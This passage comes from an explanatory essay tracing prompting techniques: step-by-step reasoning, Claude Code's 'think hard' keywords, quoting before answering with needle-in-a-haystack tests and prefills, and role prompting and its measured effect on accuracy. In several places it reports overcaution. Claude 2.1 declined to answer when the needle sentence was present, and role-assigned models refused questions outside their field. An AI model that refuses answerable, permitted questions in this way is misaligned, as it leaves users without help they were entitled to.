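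Even the larger gains overstate what an ordinary user would notice, because few people tell a model to answer directly. Many of the older models already wrote out some reasoning when the prompt gave neither instruction, and for them the phrase made little difference. It also made answers more variable, so some models began to make mistakes on questions they had otherwise got right every time. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found a gain on GSM8K more than twice as large as Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The tests differ, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of decline, but most of the decline probably happened because models came to reason step by step by default.

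OpenAI had changed its advice before these results came out. When it released o1-preview, it warned programmers that an instruction to think step by step might not help and could sometimes hurt. In a later guide to reasoning models, it told them to avoid such prompts because the models already reason internally. Within a few months of OpenAI's advice, DeepSeek gave the opposite advice for R1. It recommended that users add "Please reason step by step" to maths problems, along with a request to put the final answer in a box. It also warned that R1 sometimes skipped its reasoning, which suggests that the trained habit was not fully reliable. To prevent this, it suggested forcing every response to begin with the tag that opens the model's reasoning.

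Tests from 2026 continue to give mixed results. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) described simulated household scenes in words and questioned thirteen models about them, once with a direct prompt and once with a chain-of-thought prompt. Depending on the question, the model had to imagine the room from another viewpoint, track events in it, or write out the whole scene as structured data. The table shows how many percentage points the score changed with the chain-of-thought prompt.

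| Model | Changing viewpoint | Tracking events | Writing out the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +32.4 | +12.9 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | +23.8 | 0.0 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.2 | −2.6 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | −7.9 | −4.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −14.8 | −8.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15.6 | −1.3 | +1.1 |

Many of the losses in the last column occurred because the model had to produce valid JSON, a strict data format, and text written before the data often made the output invalid. For Mistral-7B, the share of valid output fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. A program that separated the reasoning from the answer would probably recover some of these losses, and reasoning models already separate the two.

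The viewpoint results are harder to explain, and the largest gain should be treated with some caution. Pan and colleagues calculate it from a starting score of 10.2%, but their main results give DeepSeek-V4-Flash 26.4% on viewpoint questions in English. They also left models with native long reasoning to future work. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash ran with their own reasoning switched off, the prompt may only have restored some of it. The study is good evidence that the same request can help one model and harm another, but it doesn't show that the phrase still helps a model that is already reasoning.

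Romanov and Niederer (2025) report tests on more recent models in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, a guide for life scientists that they have since updated. They asked each model to identify a protocol, with the source material placed before the task. Adding an instruction to reflect on the answer raised the success rate from 0% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 30% to 100% for Gemini 3.1 and from 10% to 30% for ChatGPT-5.4, though from only ten runs each. In another comparison, putting the task before the material was enough to raise the success rate from 0% to 100%, so the reflection may mostly have made up for a badly arranged prompt.

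Their guide also lists a 36.3% loss for "CoT + reasoning model". The figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o answering directly, so the loss comes from o1-preview's built-in reasoning, not from adding the phrase to its prompt, as a reader could easily assume. The models had to judge whether strings of letters followed a hidden pattern, a task people tend to do worse when they try to put their reasoning into words. When users had to ask for steps, they could easily leave the request out, but o1-preview users could not turn the reasoning off and had to choose a different model for such a task.

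### From "think hard" to an effort setting

Later products gave users some of that control back. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could either answer at once or reason first, and programmers using the API could set a maximum number of tokens for the reasoning. The same day, it released a preview of Claude Code, a tool in which Claude reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Claude Code set the token limit based on certain words in the user's message rather than through a visible control.

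Anthropic's April 2025 guide to Claude Code said that the phrases "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink" gave the model progressively larger budgets for reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison then found the exact amounts in the tool's source code. "Think" allowed 4,000 tokens, "think hard" 10,000, and both "think harder" and "ultrathink" 31,999. The code also included variants that the guide had not mentioned, such as "megathink".

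Claude Code's harness searched the user's message for these phrases and set the thinking budget in its request to the model accordingly. "Think hard" got a larger budget, but an equally clear request in words that weren't on the list did not. Typing the same phrase into a program that called the API directly had no effect on the budget. Users therefore had to learn a small set of commands that resembled plain English, and people who copied "ultrathink" into other products probably got much less from it than they thought.

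Anthropic then moved the choice out of the message and into settings. In September 2025, a new version of Claude Code let users turn reasoning on and off with a key. In November, Claude Opus 4.5 brought an effort setting to the API, with low, medium and high levels, which controls how many tokens the model uses for the whole response, including its reasoning. OpenAI had offered programmers a similar setting for o1 since December 2024. Around the end of 2025, Claude Code began to reason by default and Anthropic retired the keywords, so Claude Code now passed on "think hard" as ordinary text.

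In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort for Claude Opus 4.6 to medium for many subscribers and brought back one of the words, "ultrathink", as a way to ask for high effort on a single turn. This is practical because a programmer who is usually content with medium effort may hit a difficult bug, and typing a word is quicker than changing a setting and remembering to change it back.

By the time of Claude Fable 5.2, whose adaptive thinking is always on, users no longer needed to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The remaining choice is how much effort to allow, which can still matter a great deal. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness differed widely between low and maximum effort.

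## Quoting the relevant passage before answering from a long document

Quoting came from the developer first, whereas game players were asking GPT-3 to reason in steps well before OpenAI recommended it. Anthropic published the quoting technique in September 2023. Two months later, an outside tester exposed a fault in Claude that a version of the technique then largely fixed.

When a prompt contains a long document, quoting first means having the model copy out the passages relevant to the question before answering it. A model can miss a sentence in a book even when the whole book fits in its context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Claude's context window grew during 2023 from 100,000 tokens to 200,000, or about 500 pages.

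### Anthropic's test of September 2023

Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) used one issue of a daily government publication containing meeting transcripts and notices from many departments. The issue was published after Claude's training data ended, so Claude was unlikely to know its contents. Anthropic split the issue into sections and had Claude write five multiple-choice questions about each, with one right answer and three wrong ones. For each question, it then joined randomly chosen sections into a new long document. The documents came in two lengths, which Anthropic gives as 75,000 and 90,000 tokens in one place and 70,000 and 95,000 in another.

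Most of the runs used Claude Instant 1.2, a smaller and weaker model than Claude 2. When it was given only the section a question came from, it answered about 90% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic discarded the ones it got wrong. When it was given a section without the answer, it still got 34% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Anthropic compared four prompts. The first only asked the question. The second added two solved general-knowledge questions, such as who the first US president was. The third added two solved questions about other parts of the same document, and the fourth added five. Anthropic ran each prompt with and without a scratchpad, where Claude first had to copy relevant quotes. It also placed the section with the answer at the beginning, middle or end of the document.

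Copying quotes helped in every head-to-head comparison, though it took a little more time. Examples from the document also helped, and five worked better than two, but the general-knowledge examples did not seem to help. Combining quotes and examples could lower scores when the answer was at the very end of the document. Anthropic suggests that the examples pushed the passage further from the point where Claude had to answer.

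That explanation also suggests why quoting works. Claude Instant did worse the further the relevant passage was from the question at the end of the prompt, and copying the passage puts it immediately before the answer. Quoting also splits one hard task into two easier ones, as written reasoning steps do. The model can still copy the wrong passage, and then its answer will probably be wrong too.

The prompt that worked best for Claude Instant raised Claude 2's score from 93.9% to 96.1%, cutting its errors by 36%. But this prompt combined quotes with examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to quoting alone. Claude also wrote the test questions, and Anthropic found that some of the answers it had marked as correct were wrong. Because only 4% to 6% of answers counted as errors, a few bad questions could noticeably change the result.

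### One sentence among Paul Graham's essays

Greg Kamradt, an entrepreneur who works with AI, ran a simpler test in November 2023. He joined essays on startups by the investor Paul Graham and inserted one unrelated sentence, which said the best thing to do in San Francisco was to sit in Dolores Park with a sandwich. He then asked the model, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" People call this a needle-in-a-haystack test.

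According to his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, Kamradt tested GPT-4 Turbo with the sentence at 15 positions in texts of 15 lengths, then Claude 2.1 with 35 of each, or 1,225 combinations. GPT-4 graded Claude's answers. In long texts, GPT-4 Turbo began to miss the sentence when it was between 10% and 50% of the way through. Claude 2.1 became less accurate as the text grew.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reported that retrieval began to falter at about 24,000 tokens and got sharply worse at about 90,000. It called retrieval from the longest texts "basically useless" where reliability mattered, and advised giving models 8,000 to 16,000 tokens at a time.

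Kamradt did not work for Anthropic, but in the post that DailyAI reproduces, he wrote that the company had "reached out with early access". The test cost about $1,000 in API calls, and Anthropic offered him credits towards it, according to the press report *Anthropic Claude 2.1 LLM turbocharges performance, offers beta tool use*. His work was therefore closer to an invited outside test than to the players' experiments in AI Dungeon. He still published the bad results, which showed a weakness that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

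### Reluctant or unable

Anthropic replied on 6 December 2023 with *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, which argued that the model could usually find the sentence but tended not to base an answer on it. When Claude failed, it often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer. Anthropic attributed this to training that discouraged unsupported claims. SiliconANGLE's (2023) launch report fits that explanation, as it described Claude 2.1 as much more likely to decline to answer and as making half as many false statements.

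For the first of its three pieces of evidence, the company put a sentence declaring 23 May "National Needle Hunting Day" into a US spending bill. Claude found the sentence but hedged on whether the day was a real holiday, which is reasonable, since the line is odd for a law.

Anthropic next asked about a sentence Graham had written himself, about what he did a few hours before Yahoo bought his company. With Kamradt's prompt format, Claude answered correctly wherever the sentence appeared. Finally, Anthropic reran Kamradt's test with one change. It began Claude's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and the score rose from 27% to 98%.

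The last result is the strongest, because a model that could not find the sentence would not have copied it correctly. It also shows an elicitation gap of at least 71 points on this test. If the added words only made Claude attempt an answer, and 98% of its attempts were right, then it had originally attempted an answer in about 28% of cases (27 ÷ 98).

A difference in wording weakens the comparison with Graham's own sentence. The question about Yahoo repeated most of the wording of the sentence that answered it, while Kamradt asked for the "most fun" thing and his sentence named the "best" thing. Claude may have hesitated partly because of that mismatch. A better comparison would have matched the wording equally closely in both cases and changed only whether the sentence belonged in the essays.

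Anthropic's account of the Yahoo question also appears inconsistent. Anthropic first reports that Claude answered correctly at every position with the original prompt, which, if exact, left no room for improvement. It then reports that the new prompt improved performance on such questions, reaching 90–95%.

Reluctance alone also doesn't explain why length mattered so much, since the sandwich was just as out of place in a short text. Perhaps a single stray sentence matters less in 500 pages than in ten. Or Claude may have found the sentence less reliably in long texts and, being cautious, refused to answer when it was unsure. The added words would help in either case. "Reluctant rather than unable" describes the 71 points well but probably doesn't fully explain them.

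Anthropic found the remedy for the fault Kamradt had identified, and it cited his test and thanked "the community" for its experiments. The remedy closely resembled Anthropic's own September advice, because it also made Claude quote the relevant passage before answering.

### How prefilling works

Anthropic's added sentence was a prefill, text that the programmer writes at the start of the model's answer. It works as follows:

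1. The program sends the essays and the question as the user's message.
2. It adds a second message, marked as coming from the assistant, that contains only "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:".
3. The model processes everything as one text and predicts what comes after the colon.
4. The program joins the prefilled words to the continuation and shows the user the whole answer.

When the assistant's turn already begins with words that introduce a quotation, the model continues as if it had written them, and the most likely continuation is a sentence from the document. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, 2023) shows these words at the very end of the prompt, after the label that opens the assistant's turn.

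With a prefill, the probability of a continuation y is P(y | x, f) instead of P(y | x), where x is the prompt and f is the prefilled words. An instruction in the user's message changes only x, so the model can still begin with "Unfortunately". A prefill prevents this by supplying the opening words. The model could still write that no sentence is relevant, but that would be odd after a prefill that introduces a relevant sentence with a colon.

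Making a reply begin with the most relevant sentence can mislead the user when the document doesn't contain the answer. Neither Kamradt's test nor Anthropic's rerun could reveal this, because the answer was always in the text. Suppose the pharmacist with the dosage assistant asks for a child's dose, and the manual covers only adults. The reply will probably quote the adult dose. Claude 2.1's trained caution would have been useful here, but the prefill overrides it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* raised a related doubt at the time, that the added sentence might work only in the scenario Anthropic had tested.

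### The documentation and Claude 3

By May 2024 Anthropic had put both ideas into its documentation. *Prefill Claude's response* linked to the December post as an example of "highly effective prefilling". *Long context window tips* told programmers to have Claude find relevant quotes before answering, and answer only if it found some. That condition deals with the pharmacist's problem, since a model that finds no dose for children is allowed not to answer.

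A later version dropped the condition and added a fuller example, which Willison (2024) recorded that August in *Long context prompting tips*. In the example, Claude had to find quotes in a patient's records, put them between tags, and then list the information that would help a doctor with the diagnosis. The improvement of "up to 30%" promised on the same page was for putting the question after the documents, not for quoting.

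Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the needle test in *The Needle In a Haystack Test*. It gave Claude both Kamradt's original prompt and Anthropic's revised December prompt to compare models at their best. A ranking of models by this test would depend heavily on which prompt it used for Claude.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported recall above 99% for the largest version, Opus. According to AIwire (2024), Anthropic had made the test harder to pass by luck by choosing among 30 pairs of sentences and questions and hiding the sentences in a more varied set of documents. In some runs, Opus also remarked that the hidden sentence looked artificially inserted. Claude 2.1 had apparently declined to answer because the sentence seemed out of place, whereas Opus could point this out and still answer.

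Anthropic had written in December that it was constantly training Claude to be better calibrated on such tasks, but the needle results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't show whether or when training removed the fault. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* labels those results as coming from "a modified prompt" and compares them with the near-perfect recall of Claude 3 Opus. A score obtained with help in the prompt can't show how the model responds without it.

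### Citations

In January 2025 Anthropic turned part of the technique into an API feature called Citations. Programmers had previously needed elaborate prompts to get sources, and the results were often inconsistent. With Citations switched on, Claude refers to the exact sentences and passages it uses (Anthropic, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic adds source citations to Claude models* explains that the system splits the programmer's documents into sentences before Claude processes them with the question. Programmers don't pay extra for the quoted text in the response.

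*Anthropic's new Citations API* (Willison, 2025) discusses the feature in the context of retrieval-augmented generation, where a program searches documents for relevant fragments and adds them to the prompt. The model may still answer from its training data or invent details, and a reference to a particular sentence lets the reader check the answer against the source.

The published figures all come from Anthropic and a customer. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Grounds Claude Outputs with New Seamless Citations Feature* reports Anthropic's finding that its Citations feature beat most custom-built alternatives and raised recall accuracy by up to 15%. Endex, a financial software firm, claimed that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0% and that references per response rose by 20%.

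Citations automates the quoting but doesn't necessarily put the quotes before the answer. In the September 2023 test, Claude copied its quotes first, so they could influence the answer. A reference added after a claim is useful to the reader but can't help the model write the claim. Wei and colleagues had similarly found that reasoning after the answer brought no noticeable gain in arithmetic. Citations therefore replaces prompts written to get checkable sources, but only partly replaces those written to improve recall.

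Anthropic released Citations 16 months after publishing its test. The feature is not a default, because a programmer has to enable it. Willison also warned that it needed "quite a bit of assembly".

### Newer models reject prefilled answers

The December 2023 remedy no longer works in its original form on new Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the API rejects requests that end with a prefilled answer, starting with Claude Mythos Preview and the Claude 4.6 models. Older models still accept prefills. On Databricks, which also offers Claude, the user cormierjohn reported this error from Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*: "The conversation must end with a user message."

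The change affected much more than document questions. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling to skip introductions, produce formats such as JSON and keep a character consistent in role-play. By March 2026, the old page's address led to Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview*.

Anthropic's reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. It now suggests these replacements:

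| Former use of a prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, a feature that holds the answer to a set format |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt to answer directly |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clear request in the user's message |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user's message that includes the end of the interrupted text |

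Claude 2.1's failure on the needle test belongs in the third row. Anthropic now expects a plain request to be enough, but in its guide it still tells programmers to ask for relevant quotes first when a task involves long documents, and it keeps the example with the patient's records.

Another possible reason for the change is that many newer Claude models reason before they answer, and a prefill fixes the start of the answer before that reasoning begins. Programmers could once use a prefill to prevent the model from opening with a refusal, but now they can only ask it to open differently.

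### Whether quoting still helps

Anthropic's current guide gives no figure for the benefit of quoting. The 2023 measurements cover Claude Instant 1.2, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. They include a 71-point gain, but it involved a fault specific to one model and is a poor predictor of what programmers should expect today. More recent work on long documents is only indirectly relevant, because it measures how well models handle long inputs and does not compare answers with and without quotes.

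Some of this work suggests that quoting first may still help. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models and found that reliability fell as the input grew. They also considered the usual needle test too easy to reveal this. They worked for Chroma, which makes retrieval software and would benefit if programmers kept prompts short. If reliability falls because models lose track of the relevant passage among other text, copying that passage next to the answer should help, for the same reason it helped Claude Instant.

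Quoting first has less to improve when a model's recall is already close to perfect. In *Why Claude's new 1M context length is a big deal*, Alderson discusses a chart Anthropic published in 2026, in which Claude's recall stayed almost perfect at a million tokens, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined beyond 256,000 and struggled to exceed 50% at a million. This is Anthropic's own comparison, and both competitors have since released newer models. On these numbers, quoting first would add little to Claude's recall score on this test but could still help the other two. A reasoning model may also pick out the relevant passage in its reasoning without being asked, and an instruction to quote would then mostly make the evidence visible to the reader.

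Some questions, such as what a document leaves out, have no passage to quote. Willison (2025) describes a test in which Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues asked models what was missing from a text. The strongest models did well with sequences of numbers and adequately with poems, but very badly with lists of changes to computer code. Reasoning models did slightly better, though their reasoning was often longer than the original document. Fu and colleagues suggest that models struggle because they cannot attend to words that are absent. A model asked which standard clause a contract lacks would have the same difficulty, and asking it to quote the most relevant sentence first could even draw it towards a clause that is there.

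## Role prompting

Role prompting means telling a model to answer as a given character or expert. Unlike step-by-step reasoning and quoting, it became popular before anyone had good evidence that it made answers more accurate. AI Dungeon players gave GPT-3 characters to play in 2020, but the practice reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### "I want you to act as"

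Within days of ChatGPT's release, Jonas Degrave told it to act as a Linux terminal, a window where programmers type commands and read the output. Willison (2022) linked to the experiment on 5 December in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine* identifies Degrave as a researcher at DeepMind, so he was a user from outside OpenAI, but not a typical one.

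ChatGPT was not connected to a Linux machine. Its training text probably included Linux manuals and records of real sessions, so it could predict what a terminal would print. It got a simple Python calculation right. According to Willison, by the end of the experiment it was generating replies from imagined versions of itself. The role made every reply look like terminal output, whether or not a real terminal would have printed it.

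*Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* (Akın, 2022), a public collection started on 5 December, opened with a terminal prompt. The prompt matches Degrave's almost word for word, including the curly brackets for remarks in plain English, so Akın almost certainly copied it. According to prompts.chat, the collection's website, he wanted to keep his prompts organised because ChatGPT did not yet save old conversations. He started the collection five days after ChatGPT's announcement, not two weeks after, as the site says.

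The other early prompts had ChatGPT act as a translator, a job interviewer, a JavaScript console and a pronunciation helper for Turkish speakers. All five included an instruction not to write explanations. They mostly turned a talkative assistant into a tool that did one job and returned only the result. None assigned the role of a world-class expert to get a cleverer answer.

The collection became very popular on GitHub, a code-hosting site where users bookmark projects they like with stars. It had 123,927 stars by May 2025, according to *awesome-chatgpt-prompts*, a page in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source software. According to the same page, Merve Noyan used the collection to train an app that writes a prompt for any persona the user names.

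### From pasted prompts to custom GPTs

A user who relied on such a prompt had to find it and paste it into every new conversation. In March 2023, when OpenAI opened its chat models to programmers through the API, it gave them a separate place for the system prompt, called the system message. Its examples for GPT-4 that month included a Socratic tutor and a Shakespearean pirate. In its June 2023 guide, OpenAI also suggested asking the model to adopt a persona to change the style of its replies, such as an assistant that put a joke or playful comment in every paragraph.

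In November 2023, eleven months after Akın started his collection, OpenAI offered something similar to people who didn't write programs. Paying subscribers could build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions, uploaded files and a choice of tools. The builder writes "act as a job interviewer" once, and anyone who opens that GPT gets the interviewer. Because users have to choose a custom GPT, it is a tool rather than a default.

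Custom GPTs have an unusually clear link to users' own prompting. When OpenAI announced them, it wrote that many heavy users kept lists of prompts and copied them into ChatGPT by hand, and that GPTs would now do this for them. The announcement didn't name Akın's collection, though the collection's website, prompts.chat, lists the OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba among its admirers.

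The system message is harder to trace to the "act as" prompts. Developers had been giving models a character for some time, as Askell and colleagues did with their sample conversations in 2021. Users and developers were probably both relying on the obvious fact that a program that continues text will continue a character's lines if the text sets up a character.

### Making a role last

Roles also wore off. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that early versions of its chat model forgot an instruction such as "act as" some public figure after a few turns. Meta's remedy, Ghost Attention, trains the model on conversations from which most copies of the instruction have disappeared. It works like this:

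1. Take a conversation with several turns and choose an instruction, such as "Act as Napoleon".
2. Attach the instruction to every one of the user's messages, and have the current model write the last reply.
3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first.
4. Train the model to give the same last reply to this shortened conversation.

Suppose the user says hello, then asks what to cook, then asks where to go on holiday. With the instruction repeated just before the holiday question, the model has no trouble answering as Napoleon, and perhaps advises against islands. Training then shows it the same answer with the instruction two questions further back. Write c for the instruction, u₁ to uₙ for the user's messages and a₁ to aₙ for the replies. The training minimises

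−log P(aₙ | c, u₁, a₁, u₂, …, uₙ; θ)

Meta trained the model only on the last reply, aₙ, and set the loss to zero for everything before it, because the earlier replies might not match the instruction and training on them could make the model worse.

The method resembles context distillation, which *Llama 2* cites as its inspiration, but it leaves one copy of the instruction in place and trains the model to keep following it. Meta built the instructions by randomly combining public figures, languages and hobbies. It had the model list the figures and hobbies, to avoid asking it to play someone absent from its training data. Half the time, Meta shortened the instruction, for example to "Figure: Napoleon."

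Meta reports that the trained model stayed consistent for more than 20 turns, until the conversation filled its context window. It also followed "Always answer with Haiku," an instruction it had not been trained on, which suggests it had learned to follow standing instructions in general. These are Meta's own results, and they measure whether the model stays in its role, not whether its answers are right.

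Meta trained one role into the model by using context distillation on risky requests, with sentences such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". It used a scoring model to choose, case by case, whether to apply this method. By July 2023, less than eight months after the "act as" craze began, Meta had trained a model to hold any role a user gave it and to play one role by default.

Even after training, models still needed careful instructions. In October 2025, Anthropic was telling companies to list common situations and expected responses in the prompt so that their chatbot would stay in character.

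### Style, scope and accuracy

Suppose the pharmacist with the dosage assistant begins her prompt with "You are a senior hospital pharmacist." The sentence could have three different effects:

- Style: the assistant uses clinical vocabulary and a formal tone.
- Scope: it keeps to medicines, and perhaps declines a question about her tenancy agreement.
- Accuracy: it gets more doses right.

A user can see changes in style and scope from a single response. Accuracy is harder to judge. If C is the set of all possible responses that contain the correct dose, then with the role r added to the prompt x,

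accuracy = the sum of P(y | x, r) over every response y in C

The role changes the probability of nearly every response. But if it only shifts probability from casually worded correct responses to clinically worded correct ones, the pharmacist gets an answer that sounds more expert but is no more likely to be right. This effect probably explains much of people's faith in expert roles.

Anthropic also had faith in role prompting for a long time. Its guide *Give Claude a role*, online by May 2024, recommended roles for difficult mathematics, logic and code, and added that there was rarely a reason not to try one. Its evidence was a riddle in which two ducks are in front of a duck, two are behind a duck, and one is in the middle. Asked how many ducks there were, Claude answered five. When addressed as "a master logic bot", it answered that the riddle was ambiguous and that there could be anywhere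 from three to five.

The second response is arguably better, since both three and five fit the wording, though a row of four has no duck in the middle. But the difference could be due to chance, since there is only one response to each prompt, or to the role prompt also telling Claude that it was facing a logic puzzle.

In 2025 Anthropic still said that a role could "dramatically improve" Claude's performance. That November it listed the benefits as accuracy in complex work such as legal analysis, a suitable tone, and better focus on the task. In the main example, Claude reviewed a software licence. It found the agreement standard when it had no role, but advised against signing when given the role of general counsel at a large technology company.

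Here too the prompts differed in more than the role. The second also included a request for a professional opinion and the fact that the software was for the company's core data infrastructure. That information would help any lawyer give a more useful answer. The responses seem to differ on the contract's terms. In the response to the plain prompt, the company keeps ownership of its modifications, while in the other the vendor gets joint ownership. The contract isn't shown, so a reader can't tell which response is correct. To test the role, Anthropic would have had to remove from the second prompt only the words that made Claude a general counsel.

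### Expert roles on questions with right answers

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of comparison on a large scale in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. 112 of the roles were occupations, and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the person the model was talking to. Each kind of prompt had two wordings, so each model received about 1.56 million prompts. The comparison prompt contained only the question. A later revision of the paper covers nine open models from four families, including some from 2024.

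None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without a role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than roles that didn't (a lawyer rather than a doctor on legal questions, for example). The estimated effect was 0.004, or about four more correct answers in a thousand, but it doesn't show whether a matching role is better than no role.

The score rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues chose the best role for each question after seeing the answers, but much of this gain could be luck. If a model guessed at random among four options each time the role changed, at least one of ten roles would produce the right answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), even though none of them had helped. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods did little better than picking one at random, and for one model they did worse.

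They didn't test closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, so Anthropic could reasonably have replied that its own model was different. A December 2025 report by Savir Basil, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues weakens that reply. It belongs to the same Wharton series as the June 2025 study of "think step by step". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the researchers gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 more of similar difficulty, in science, engineering and law. Each model answered with no role, as an expert in the subject, as an expert in another subject, or as a layperson or child.

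Expert roles brought no consistent gain. The few improvements were small and limited to particular models, and even on physics questions, a model told it was a physics expert did about as well as one given no role. Playing a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. A role can therefore make a model's answers worse much more easily than it can make them better. This makes sense if post-training has already taught the model to answer as well as it can, because telling it "you are an expert" would then add little.

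Some models also refused to answer questions outside their assigned field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts at a question. Narrowing the model's scope therefore lowered its accuracy, since it might have refused questions it could otherwise have answered correctly.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles reduced accuracy. They tested twelve roles on six models, some of which had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest description of an expert and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least three with two dice as 35 in 36. When given the role of a mathematician, it miscounted the outcomes and answered incorrectly.

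They suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. That is a guess, though it fits the finding that longer descriptions did more harm. Length may also explain why their result is worse than Zheng and colleagues', whose roles were only a few words long.

Hu and colleagues cite earlier work, by Kong and colleagues among others, in which role-play did improve reasoning without worked examples. The role may have helped because a character who explains things makes the model write out its steps, as in AI Dungeon. If so, models that reason by default would gain little from a role. The models trained on R1's output fit this only partly, because they improved at reasoning, coding and science with almost any role. The role didn't have to match the subject, so the extra text may have mattered more than the expertise.

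### Advice, tone and other open-ended work

Multiple-choice tests can't measure whether a role makes advice more useful, and people who defend roles are usually thinking of tasks like giving advice. Meincke himself told Knowledge at Wharton that roles are "still immensely useful" because they change the kind of response a user gets.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question without a role, with a general instruction such as "You are an expert economist", and with a more detailed role from a set of 38. A similarity search selected the detailed role, either alone or with a second model making the final choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the responses out of five without being shown which prompt had produced them.

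| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 | 4.390 |
| General expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 | 4.373 |
| Detailed role, search alone | 3.896 | 4.514 | 3.986 | 4.349 |
| Detailed role, search and model | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 | 4.382 |

Roles made the responses deeper but less clear, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score. The type of question mattered more. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, responses with the best-chosen detailed role scored 4.403, compared with 4.376 without a role. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, responses without a role scored higher, by 4.435 to 4.319. This may be because an anxious patient welcomes a doctor's caution, whereas a role mostly adds jargon to an explanation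 of inflation.

Even the gain in depth should be treated with some caution. Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology, so a judge could be expected to find more of it. Those responses were also longer, and AI judges tend to favour length. The gain for advice was only 0.027 points on a five-point scale, and no patients or doctors marked the responses.

Hu and colleagues, who also used an AI judge, found larger effects. With long descriptions of an expert, scores out of ten rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions, but fell by 0.65 for coding. They attribute the gains to format and tone. A professional email, for instance, gained a subject line and specific questions, and its score rose from 7 to 9. A "Safety Monitor" role also narrowed what the model would answer, as its user would want. On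 one test, the model refused 70.9% of attempts to get round its safeguards, up from 53.2%.

PRISM is a system for training only the useful part of role prompting into a model. The model writes questions for each role, answers them with and without the role, and compares the two answers. PRISM then trains a small add-on to the weights on the answers that the role improved, and a switch keeps the original model for everything else. The reported results are better style and safety with no loss of accuracy. Since the model judges its own answers, the training may also favour ones that merely look professional.

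### What the guides advise now

Role prompting shows that a developer can adopt a mistaken belief about a technique along with the technique. Products mostly adopted the uses of role prompting that worked. System messages and custom GPTs are good for setting a tone and keeping an assistant to one job, as Akın's first prompts did. Anthropic also promised accuracy in its guides, and still did in November 2025, two years after the first version of the paper by Zheng and colleagues.

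Anthropic's current guide, in a copy from November 2026, no longer claims that a role improves accuracy. It recommends giving Claude a role because doing so "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and gives the example of a coding assistant that specialises in Python. The omission may be deliberate, because the same guide does claim that worked examples improve accuracy. But Anthropic gives no reason for the change, and it also shortened much of its other advice when it merged its separate pages into one, so the new research may have had nothing to do with the change.

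OpenAI included a role line in its suggested structure for GPT-4.1 prompts in April 2025, and the structure in its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* begins with one. In the newer guide, OpenAI recommends that the role line take one or two sentences and define the model's "function, context, and job". Tone goes under a personality heading, and the goal and success criteria have their own headings. OpenAI also warns programmers not to use personality to make up for unclear goals or missing instructions.

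OpenAI's template separates the role from details that the older advice combined with it. In Anthropic's licence example, the general counsel role came with a company, a purpose for the software and a request for an opinion. A prompt that follows OpenAI's structure would include all three even if it didn't mention a lawyer. A programmer who writes "You are a world-class attorney" in the role line still has to tell the model which party it represents.

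## Automatic rewriting of users' prompts, from image keywords to prompt improvers

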